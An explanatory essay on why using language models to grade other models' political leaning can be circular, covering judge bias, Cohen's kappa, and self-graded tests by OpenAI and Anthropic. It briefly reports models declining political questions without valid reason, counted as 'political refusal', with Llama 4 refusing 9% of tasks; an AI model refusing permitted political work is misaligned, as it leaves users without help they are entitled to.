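# Circularity when language models are used to measure the political leanings of language models

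## How the political leaning of a language model is scored

A large language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that writes an answer to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them about taxes, abortion and immigration, and researchers have tried for several years to measure whether the answers favour one political side. Most studies find that the answers lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered three sets of political questions, and all six scored left of centre on each set.

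A model's political leaning score depends on a series of decisions, and a language model often makes some of them. It may draft the questions or grade the answers. If the grading model leans the same way as the model being tested, its grades may not show that lean.

Studies also number the political scale differently, and some give the left negative scores. In the worked examples below, a positive score means left and a negative score means right.

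### One question in four steps

To score a language model's political leaning, researchers choose questions, such as whether people who have lived in a country for years without legal status should be able to apply for residency. They then collect the model's answers, code each one (turn it into a category or a number) and combine the codes into a score.

**Choosing the questions.** Many studies borrow questions from surveys of voters. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) took theirs from the national election studies of Britain, the United States and Australia, then built pairs that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". A language model proposed the pairs of terms and the researchers reviewed them. Changing the terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight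 models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The wording therefore has some influence on the result, and in this study a language model helped write it.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the test prompts in *IssueBench* from records of real conversations. They collected 1.77 million user prompts and, after a first filter, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out those about political issues and, among these, the requests for help with writing. GPT-4's judgments of political relevance matched human labels on 94.7% of 1,000 prompts. The process produced 212 issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", which combine into 2.49 million test prompts.

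**Collecting the answers.** The researchers put the questions to the tested model, whose leaning they want to know. It may have to pick from five options ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or it may write freely. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, Röttger and colleagues sampled five per prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results for eight models on the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Across 300 variants of the test, the models' positions shifted significantly with the answer format, the language, the phrasing of the instructions, and whether the models were asked to reason in free text before choosing an option.

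**Coding each answer.** A ticked option is already a code. An essay needs a reader, and three terms describe the programs that do the reading:

- A *stance classifier* labels a text as for, against or neutral on a stated issue.
- A *model annotator* is a language model that labels any kind of text, party manifestos and news articles included.
- A *model judge* is a language model that scores or labels the output of a language model.

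The terms overlap, and a single model can fit all three.

A model judge works from a written instruction. The one in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) is short: the judge receives a question, two options and a text, and must return a single digit for the option that the text supports, or a third digit if it supports neither. For the residency question, an instruction of this type could run as follows:

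> The answer below addresses whether long-term residents without legal status should be able to apply for residency. Option A is yes, and option B is no. Reply 0 if the answer explicitly or implicitly favours A, 1 if it explicitly or implicitly favours B, and 2 if it favours neither. Give only the digit.

The difficult part of the instruction is "between the lines". An answer might have three paragraphs on families and one sentence on the cost to public services. It is unclear from the instruction whether that counts as balance or implicit support for option A, so the result depends on the judge's training.

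Some instructions ask for finer distinctions. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge compares an answer with one left-wing and one right-wing answer, then scores it from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right). Subtracting that score from 3 gives a scale from +2 for left to −2 for right. The judge also scores helpfulness, so the tested model can't earn a good mark by avoiding a position. The judges in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also flag four ways an answer can favour a side, including loaded framing and the omission of one side's arguments. A majority vote decides each flag.

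**Combining the codes.** Suppose the tested model gives ten answers to the residency question, and the judge codes two of them +2, four +1, three 0 and one −1. The codes add up to 7, so the mean is +0.7, moderately left. If the three zeros were refusals, researchers who drop refusals would divide 7 by the remaining seven answers and report +1.0.

Someone must also decide whether support on each issue counts as left or right. Support for residency, for example, counts as left and support for a border wall as right. Established questionnaires have similar problems. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reverse-engineers the scoring of the Political Compass Test and finds unequal weights on its axes. It also finds that degenerate answers tend to land artificially in the centre, so a model that gives no usable answers can be scored as moderate.

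The arithmetic in this last step doesn't require a language model. Researchers use language models earlier, to draft or select questions and especially to code the answers.

### Why researchers handed the coding to models

Multiple-choice tests need almost no coding, but they are unlike most of what people do with a chatbot, and the option a model picks often differs from the stance it takes when it writes at length. Researchers who switched to free text for these reasons soon had more than people could read. Röttger and colleagues ran their experiments on a reduced set of 636,000 prompts. At five answers each, that is 3.18 million texts for every tested model, which would take one person about 26 working years to read at one minute per text.

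Two people instead labelled 500 answers, and their labels served as the reference for choosing a stance classifier from 13 language models, each tried with eight different instructions. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B did best, scoring 0.77 on macro F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The score rose to 0.88 when "only for" was merged with "mostly for" and "only against" with "mostly against", and the classifier almost never mistook support for opposition. Llama-3.1 70B was also one of the eight tested models, so some of the answers it labelled were its own.

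Confidence in such labels comes largely from one early result. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content. One task was to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral towards Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Trained research assistants supplied the correct labels. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost.

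The study has limits that its title does not convey. ChatGPT annotated texts written by people, so the study did not test it as a judge of model output. The study measured accuracy only on texts that both research assistants had labeled the same way, which excluded the most doubtful cases. Even on simple yes-or-no questions of relevance, ChatGPT's accuracy varied from 83% on one set of tweets to 59% on another.

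Later work has extended and qualified the finding. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites several studies in which GPT-4 matched or beat human coders. According to the overview in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), models do well on fairly objective tasks, such as finding the names in a text, and struggle more with subjective ones, particularly in the social sciences. Judging the slant of an essay on immigration is surely a subjective task.

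Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how labelling errors affect a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the most capable models in the set, and half were wrong with small models. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing under some settings. Better models carried less risk, but model performance accounted for only a small part of the differences in risk, so today's stronger models may not remove the problem. They also reviewed 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling and found that 48 disregarded validation.

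Labeling errors do not necessarily cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) points out that an annotator that overuses the neutral label makes public opinion look less polarized than it is. Models also err in different directions, so a team that changes models halfway through a project may reverse its own finding.

### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. It is easy to confuse with *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that gives the same person the same reading every morning is reliable, but its readings have poor validity as a measure of fitness, and repeating the measurement will not improve that validity.

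Gilardi and colleagues reported that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at its normal setting and 97% of the time at a less random setting, while pairs of trained annotators agreed 79% of the time and pairs of crowd workers 56%. Because the ChatGPT figures compare two runs of one program rather than two people, they are evidence of reliability only in a narrow sense. Even that consistency can depend on keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), labels for interpretive tasks varied significantly when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

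Raw percentages of agreement have a further weakness, because two coders will agree on some texts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 answers about immigration into "left" and "not left":

| | Coder B: left | Coder B: not left | Total |
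|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Coder A: not left | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Coders A and B agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A uses "left" 60% of the time and coder B 50%, so by chance both would choose "left" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the answers and "not left" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

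The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. If each coder labelled 90 of the 100 answers "left", their expected agreement by chance would be 82%, so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

*PoliticsBench* (2026), a test that draws out political values through role-play, used three model judges from different developers (xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic), chosen because they had landed at different points of the political spectrum in earlier trials. Kappa between the judges was 0.84 to 0.91, which is high agreement. This does not show that their labels are right, because judges that share an error also agree.

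### Why the scores matter outside research

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the violation can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the system.

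The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance on 11 December 2025, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules to comply, and it expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise. Agencies that want more than the standard documents may ask a vendor for the results and method of the vendor's own bias tests. One example given in the guidance is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance does not set a passing score or specify who or what should do the grading.

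By late 2026 the agencies had taken different approaches. A Pentagon memo of 20 October provides contract templates for both principles and treats compliance as mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, softened its language. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come (law firm Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers and report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output.

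OpenAI and Anthropic both publish political bias scores for their models, using language models as the graders. The government may soon do something similar, since in the same clause it reserves the right to run "automated assessments" of a contractor's model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". If those assessments cover free-text answers, a program will have to code them, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

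## When a measurement by language models is circular

A measurement is *circular* if it relies on an instrument that may share the property being measured and that has not been independently checked. A language model used as a judge may lean the same way as the models it grades, but this alone does not make its grades wrong. An independent check is evidence of the judge's accuracy that does not come from language models that may have the same leaning, usually labels that people have given to a sample of the answers.

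A judge model that hasn't been checked for political leaning could have none, and its scores could be exactly right. But nobody could tell from the scores alone whether it had put the centre of the political scale in the right place.

Judges also make ordinary errors, such as missing a "not" or taking sarcasm literally. These have little to do with the judge's politics, so over many answers they tend to skew the results in both directions, and a second reader will often spot them. But errors from a shared leaning keep skewing the results in the same direction, and a second model with that leaning will probably miss them too.

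Unreliability shows up when researchers run the judge again. Circularity does not, since the judge brings the same leaning to every run.

A measurement can also be stable and invalid without being circular. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied a benchmark in which model judges compare answers to 500 difficult user queries. The judges scored the answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and gave an overall verdict. On average, the criteria left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained, so the judges were largely not following their own instructions. The benchmark's formula for turning verdicts into a ranking still produced a near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.998). The fault lies in the instructions and the formula, and it could occur with a judge that had no preferences.

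### The thermometer objection

A measurement isn't circular just because the instrument has the property it measures. A mercury thermometer works by taking on the temperature of whatever it touches, and nobody calls its readings circular.

The objection is correct, and it is the reason for the second half of the definition. A thermometer can be checked against melting ice because the temperature at which ice melts does not depend on the thermometer. Researchers can check a model judge in the same way by giving it texts whose slant they know from another source. Röttger and colleagues used a Llama classifier that graded some of its own answers, but they checked it against human labels.

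*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) rejects this defence. It argues that when one model evaluates another, a judgment can only justify judgments of the same nature, so neither a better model nor a calibrated evaluator can break the circle. This is persuasive if the evaluator is calibrated against other language models, but much less so if it is calibrated against human labels. Once researchers know how often the evaluator errs on texts that people have labelled, their trust in it rests on those people and on the assumption that new texts resemble the labelled ones.

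The harder problem is finding a neutral text to calibrate the judges against. People disagree about which essay on immigration is neutral, and some scholars doubt that a neutral position exists. In the role-play test *PoliticsBench*, three judges scored a clearly left-leaning text, a clearly right-leaning text and a balanced text as controls. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. Whether +15.5 indicates a bias in the judges depends on whether the balanced text is actually neutral. The judges also agreed most closely on that text, with a standard deviation of 1.59, against 7.76 and 10.57 for the others.

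Either the judges place the centre about 15 points too far to the right, so that they score a balanced text as left-leaning, or the "balanced" text actually leaned left. The scores alone can't show which is true, so people from both political sides would have to judge whether the text was balanced. If they agreed that it was, and if the same correction applied along the whole scale, the average scores of seven of the eight tested models would fall from between +25 and +39 to between +9 and +23. Grok, the only model with a negative average, would move from about −8 to −23.

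### Four cases, from strongest to weakest

Circularity is a matter of degree. The cases below run from the most to the least direct link between the judge and the tested model. A more direct link does not necessarily produce a larger error.

Circularity is most direct when a model rates its own answers, because a habit that slants an answer can also keep the model from detecting the slant. For example, a model that treats "undocumented migrants" as the neutral term will use it when writing and won't flag it when grading. *PoliticsBench* is a partial case, because Claude was both a tested model and one of the three judges. The paper acknowledges the conflict and averages the three judges' scores, so Claude's rating of its own answers counts for a third of the result.

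A measurement can also be circular when the judge comes from the same family as the model it judges. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may share habits of wording and emphasis. But the developer's name is an imperfect guide to family. Much of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4 came from OpenAI's GPT models, so a GPT model judging Phi-4 is closer to a same-family judge than to an unrelated one.

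The circularity is weaker when the judge comes from another developer but has the same leaning. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a judge from a different company will probably lean the same way as the tested model. Changing the company removes any bias a judge has towards its own model family, but a tendency shared by models from many companies remains.

The weakest form of circularity can occur even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose a developer decides that a neutral answer gives both sides the same number of arguments, trains its model to do this, and then publishes a test in which a judge counts each side's arguments and the score is the difference. The model will score close to zero. If the judge counts perfectly, the score accurately measures whether the model follows the rule. But it is poor evidence of neutrality, even if the judge comes from a rival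 company, because the developer used the same definition to train the model and to test it. If the model always puts the left's arguments first and words them more warmly, the test won't detect it. In this case, outsiders can at least dispute the rule if the developer publishes it.

### The parts of a score

A simple equation separates the errors that matter in a comparison from those that do not:

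score = true leaning + judge's general shift + judge's special treatment of that tested model + noise

The *general shift* is how far a judge moves every score left or right. *Special treatment* is any further shift that applies to only one tested model. It can come from self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. *Noise* is random variation from one answer to the next.

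Take two tested models, A with a true leaning of +20 and B with +5. Both lean left, and the gap between them is 15 points. Their judge has a general shift of −15, perhaps because left-leaning wording looks ordinary to it. Leaving noise aside, the scores come out as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leaning | +20 | +5 | 15 |
| Scores with a general shift of −15 | +5 | −10 | 15 |
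| Scores with a further −10 for A alone | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Scores from another judge with the same errors | −5 | −10 | 5 |

With the general shift alone, the judge still finds that A is 15 points to the left of B, so a study can safely report that difference. Reporting B as right-leaning would be wrong, because B leans left and only appears right-leaning on the judge's shifted scale.

Special treatment of one model also distorts the comparison. The judge might take another 10 points off A's score because A is the judge's own model and its style of argument seems especially even-handed to the judge. A would then appear to lean right, and the gap would shrink to 5. If the judge took off another 20 points instead, A would score −15 and appear to be to the right of B.

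Another judge with the same errors gives the same scores, so the two judges agree perfectly and their average is as wrong as either score. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. If single answers vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 20, then 400 answers give A an average score of −5 with a standard error of 1, but that average is still 25 points from the true value.

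No statistical method can correct this from the judges' scores alone, because different combinations of leaning and error produce the same scores. The scores in the second row of the table could come from leanings of +20 for A and +5 for B with a judge shift of −15, or from leanings of +5 for A and −10 for B with no shift. In the third row, A's score of −5 could come from a leaning of +20 with special treatment, or from a leaning of +10 without it. Adding judges that share the error does not help.

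Disagreement between judges is more informative. If another judge scored B at 0 where this one gave −10, at least one of them would be wrong, although the scores would not show which.

The equation is simplified in assuming that a judge shifts every text by the same amount. A real judge may shift answers on abortion more than answers on taxes. Judges may also stretch the right half of the scale. In *PoliticsBench*, they scored the right-leaning control text 78 points from the balanced one and the left-leaning text only 35 points from it. The two texts may simply have differed in how strongly they leaned, but if the judges did stretch the scale, even the measured gaps between models would be unreliable.

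### Models that assess their own words

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had language models rate their own descriptions of people. The study, first released in October 2024 and published in a journal in January 2026, covers 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, from activists to generals. The researchers gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in every official United Nations language it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. In the published example, Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

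The new conversation reduced refusals, since the models treated the text as someone else's, but each model was still reading text it had written.

The researchers had 257,417 ratings after removing refusals, mix-ups and people whom too few models could describe. The ratings differed clearly by language and by the models' country of origin. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. Among the American models, Google's Gemini gave relatively favourable ratings to figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty.

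Buyl and colleagues decided against using one judge for all the descriptions because that judge's ideology would have biased the results unpredictably. They also considered having every model rate every description, which would have helped separate bias in the writing from bias in the rating, but they judged this too complex to analyse and far too expensive.

Self-rating makes it harder to compare models, because each model brings its own general shift to the equation. A single judge's general shift is the same for every tested model, so it cancels when two models are compared. Suppose two models write equally warm descriptions of a trade union leader, but one rates its own text as positive and the other rates its own as neutral. The study would record a difference in their attitudes to the union leader. The paper acknowledges that each rating captures both how a model writes and how it judges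 what it wrote.

The models used the scale differently. Teuken, a European model, chose "very negative" unusually often. Buyl and colleagues point out that subtracting each model's average doesn't work on a scale with fixed ends. Every model gave the top rating to Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis, and the subtraction would have created disagreement about him where there was none. They instead averaged the ratings over people with the same political tag, such as environmentalism, and centred those averages for much of the analysis. This removes a model's overall tendency to rate people high or low, but it can't remove a tendency to classify praise for environmentalists as neutral and praise for nationalists as strongly positive.

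The tags also came from a language model, GPT-4, which assigned them from Wikipedia summaries. The researchers spot-checked the tags but did not systematically compare them with human labels. They argue that tagging errors affect only which patterns the study can find, because they used the same tags for every model they tested.

The study claims only that models differ from one another, and it assumes no neutral position. That claim seems well supported because the differences strongly follow language and region. It is unknown how much of each difference comes from the descriptions themselves, which are what users see.

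Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, used what they call a Socratic method, asking models to choose instead of rate. Seven fairly small open models each wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 American political topics that GPT-4o had generated. Each model then saw its own two articles, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the one it preferred. Cohere's Command R picked the Democratic article 52% of the time and Phi-4 76%, with the other five in between. When the models could also pick an article written without partisan instructions, all seven still picked the Democratic article most often, although Command R did so only narrowly.

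Kennedy and colleagues present the closed loop as an advantage, because human raters are expensive and have biases of their own. This is partly right, since if the aim is to find out what a model prefers, its choice is the data and needs no outside judge. But inferring a political leaning from that preference assumes that the two articles were equally good. A model that writes dull Republican articles might choose the Democratic one for its prose. Kennedy and colleagues concede that a model might choose an article because it seems less biased, but they leave such explanations outside the paper's scope.

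Having Phi-4 judge articles by other writers would help to separate the possibilities. If it still chose the Democratic side 76% of the time, the cause would more likely be its preferences as a judge than the way it writes. If the figure fell to about half, its writing would be the more likely cause.

The study used human raters only for a separate set of articles on economic news. Ten annotators labelled 500 of these as socialist, capitalist or neutral, and their labels matched the instructions used to write the articles 75% of the time. When models and people each picked the neutral article out of three, Cohen's kappa between them was 0.40 to 0.47, which is moderate agreement. The study did not make the same comparison for the Democratic and Republican articles, so the political result has no independent check.

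### Models that grade one another

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, published a test in July 2025 that comes close to the all-against-all design. In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, four models had to agree or disagree with each of 2,500 political statements in one sentence. All four then graded all 10,000 responses on a scale from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left), with 0.5 as the centre, which produced 40,000 grades.

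| | Average score of its answers | Average score it gave as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 0.693 |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 0.658 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most left-leaning answers of any model and, as a judge, also gave the most left-leaning scores. This is the opposite of the worked example, in which the judge treated left-leaning text as ordinary and scored it too far right. A judge's own leaning therefore does not reliably predict which way its scores will shift, so researchers have to measure the shift directly.

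Promptfoo also reports that GPT-4.1 favours itself, but the reported scores don't show special treatment. GPT-4.1 scored its own answers at 0.768, and the other three judges scored them at 0.738 on average. A higher score means a more left-wing answer, not a better one, and GPT-4.1 also rated other models' answers as more left-wing than the other judges did. It scored Grok's answers at 0.685, while the other judges, Grok included, averaged about 0.645. The gap was therefore about 0.04 for Grok's answers and 0.03 for its own.

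The scores of the four judges correlated at 0.923 to 0.942, and Promptfoo concludes that its main findings hold across judges. These correlations support the ranking of the models fairly well, but not the headline claim that all popular models are left of centre, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. If all four judges scored answers 0.2 too far to the left, the correlations would be the same, but GPT-4.1 would really be at 0.545, close to the centre, and Grok and Claude would be slightly right of centre. Nothing in the test suggests an error that large, but the judges' agreement is not evidence against it.

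Promptfoo relies even more heavily on agreement between the judges for another result. All four judges scored Grok 0.12 to 0.16 lower on topics related to Elon Musk, who founded the company behind it, than on topics in general. Promptfoo takes this to mean that Grok is harsh on Musk's companies, and adds, "This isn't judge bias." Comparing each judge's scores for Grok across topics does remove any bias that affects all topics equally, but it would not remove a tendency, shared by all four judges, to score texts about Musk lower. The grading instructions also define a low score as right-wing and do not mention harshness, so the judges may have agreed on something other than harshness.

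In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 models adapt to the politics of Brazilian users. To avoid imposing their own view of left and right, they had several language models classify pairs of opposing statements and kept only the pairs on which these judges were unanimous. This filter removes pairs on which the judges make different mistakes, but not pairs on which they all make the same mistake.

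*Poli-Bias* (2026) does more to avoid circularity. It tests whether models treat two countries in a conflict alike by comparing their answers to matched requests. The judge was Claude, and the study tested no models from Anthropic, Claude's developer, so Claude never rated itself or a model from its own family. GLM-4.7, a model from another family, then scored all the answers again, and the rankings of the tested models were consistent across the two judges. Hiding the countries' identities from the judge changed the scores only slightly. Claude also agreed reasonably well with two people who scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' grades.

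Using GLM-4.7 as a second judge could expose only errors that it did not share with Claude. Hiding the countries could expose a bias common to both judges, as long as the bias depended on recognising the country. There is no obvious way to do the same for left and right, because a judge can't score an answer's slant if the slant is hidden. Human ratings can also be used to check scores for political slant, although 50 pairs would reveal a large shared error more readily than a small one.

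## Developers' tests graded by their own models

*Poli-Bias* avoided using its judge, Claude, to grade models made by Claude's developer, Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, each used one of their own models as the grader in the political bias tests they published in October and November 2025, and the models being graded included the grader itself.

Developers use their own models as graders largely for convenience. OpenAI wanted an automated test that it could repeat as its models changed. Anthropic had published manual assessments since February 2025 but wanted to cover thousands of prompts, which it considered too laborious to do by hand.

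### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. The five questions on each topic run from emotionally charged liberal wording, through a neutral version, to equally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one opens with the claim that the country is being invaded. OpenAI wants a model's reasoning and coverage to stay neutral across all five.

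The grader is GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation*: echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
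- *Asymmetric coverage*: stressing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
- *Political refusal*: declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader lists the problems it finds on each axis, scores them, and gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. This score has no political direction, so an answer that inflames a liberal user and one that inflames a conservative user can both receive 0.4. Direction appears only when OpenAI compares the types of question. It found that strongly charged liberal questions pulled the answers away from objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

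OpenAI tested the older models GPT-4o and o3 and the newer GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking. It reported worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and about 30% less bias in the GPT-5 models. When the models did show bias, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's language.

A 30 per cent improvement on scores of 0.107 and 0.138 is a small change, about 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If GPT-5 thinking scored answers from its own model family too low by that much, perhaps because they attribute opinions to others in a way it tends to rate as balanced, the same improvement would appear without any real change. The results don't show that this happened, but a grader from another family would have made it easier to rule out.

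A percentage reduction in bias also depends on what score an unbiased answer receives. OpenAI created a reference answer to every question to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even these did not score zero, which OpenAI attributes to strict grading. Suppose the reference answers contained no real bias and scored 0.04. Then GPT-4o's 0.107 would represent 0.067 of real bias, and a GPT-5 score of 0.075 would represent 0.035. The true reduction would be nearly half, compared with a measured reduction of about 30%, so in this example the grader's error understates the improvement in OpenAI's newer models.

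The reference answers follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI used these answers to develop the grading instructions and then to check the grader's accuracy. This check can show whether the grader misapplies OpenAI's standard, but not whether the standard itself is slanted, and OpenAI says it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models. This is the weakest form of circularity described earlier. Outsiders can read the Model Spec, but they have less information about the grader, because OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often people agreed with its grades.

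OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of those responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT responses were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.17% of the political ones, or about one in 575.

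The reported rate of 0.01% shows that the grader rarely raises false alarms, since those would count towards it too. But it doesn't measure the bias that the grader misses. A grader that missed nine in ten biased answers would report 0.01% when the true rate was 0.1%, though that would still be low.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares each model's answers to two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and another favouring Republican healthcare policy. The test uses 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories.

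Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the results on three measures. The main one, *even-handedness*, is whether both requests received equally helpful answers. *Opposing perspectives* is how far an answer acknowledges the other side, and *refusals* is whether it declines the task. To judge helpfulness, the grader compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on creativity and execution, and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the code repository that accompanies the post.

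For even-handedness, the grader has three options: answer A is better, answer B is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful. Anthropic does not simply record the letter that the grader writes. Before a language model writes a word or symbol, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and Anthropic takes the probability of the letter C. A cut-off of 0.5 then turns that probability into a verdict. Four invented pairs show the effect:

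| | A better | B better | C: similar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | Even-handed |
| Pair 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Even-handed |
| Pair 3 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.45 | Not even-handed |
| Pair 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not even-handed |

A model with these four results would score 50%. Pair 3 fails even though C is the most likely option and the grader hardly favours either side. The final percentage also doesn't show which side received the better answer. Two models that each fail 10% of pairs both score 90%, even if one favours the left in every failed pair and the other favours each side equally often.

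The published scores were as follows:

| Tested model | Even-handed pairs | Failed pairs out of 1,350 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 41 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 81 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 149 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 459 |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 35%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

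Some of the differences between models may come from how the test was set up. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its consumer app, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation, and had recently updated that prompt to ask for even-handed behaviour. Grok and Llama also had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 could partly reflect those instructions, whichever model does the grading.

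On the day of the release, Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* described the pairs of prompts and reported that Claude had outperformed ChatGPT, but did not mention that a Claude model had done the grading.

### Hall's objection and Anthropic's answer

Andrew Hall, a political scientist who used human raters in his own study of slant, argues that an AI should not grade itself for political bias. Such self-grading is the most direct form of circularity, even if the grader doesn't deliberately favour its own work.

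Anthropic's account of its training gives the objection some support. Since early 2024, it has rewarded Claude in training for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives with nuance instead of defending only one side's position. Anthropic calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias", so a grader trained this way checks answers against the standard it was rewarded for meeting.

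One of Anthropic's stated aims is for Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This is especially hard for Claude to grade. A model can compare two essays for evidence, structure and tone, but only conservatives can say whether they recognise their own case in the conservative essay. If Claude has learned only a weak version of an argument, it will write that version and may later accept it as the full one.

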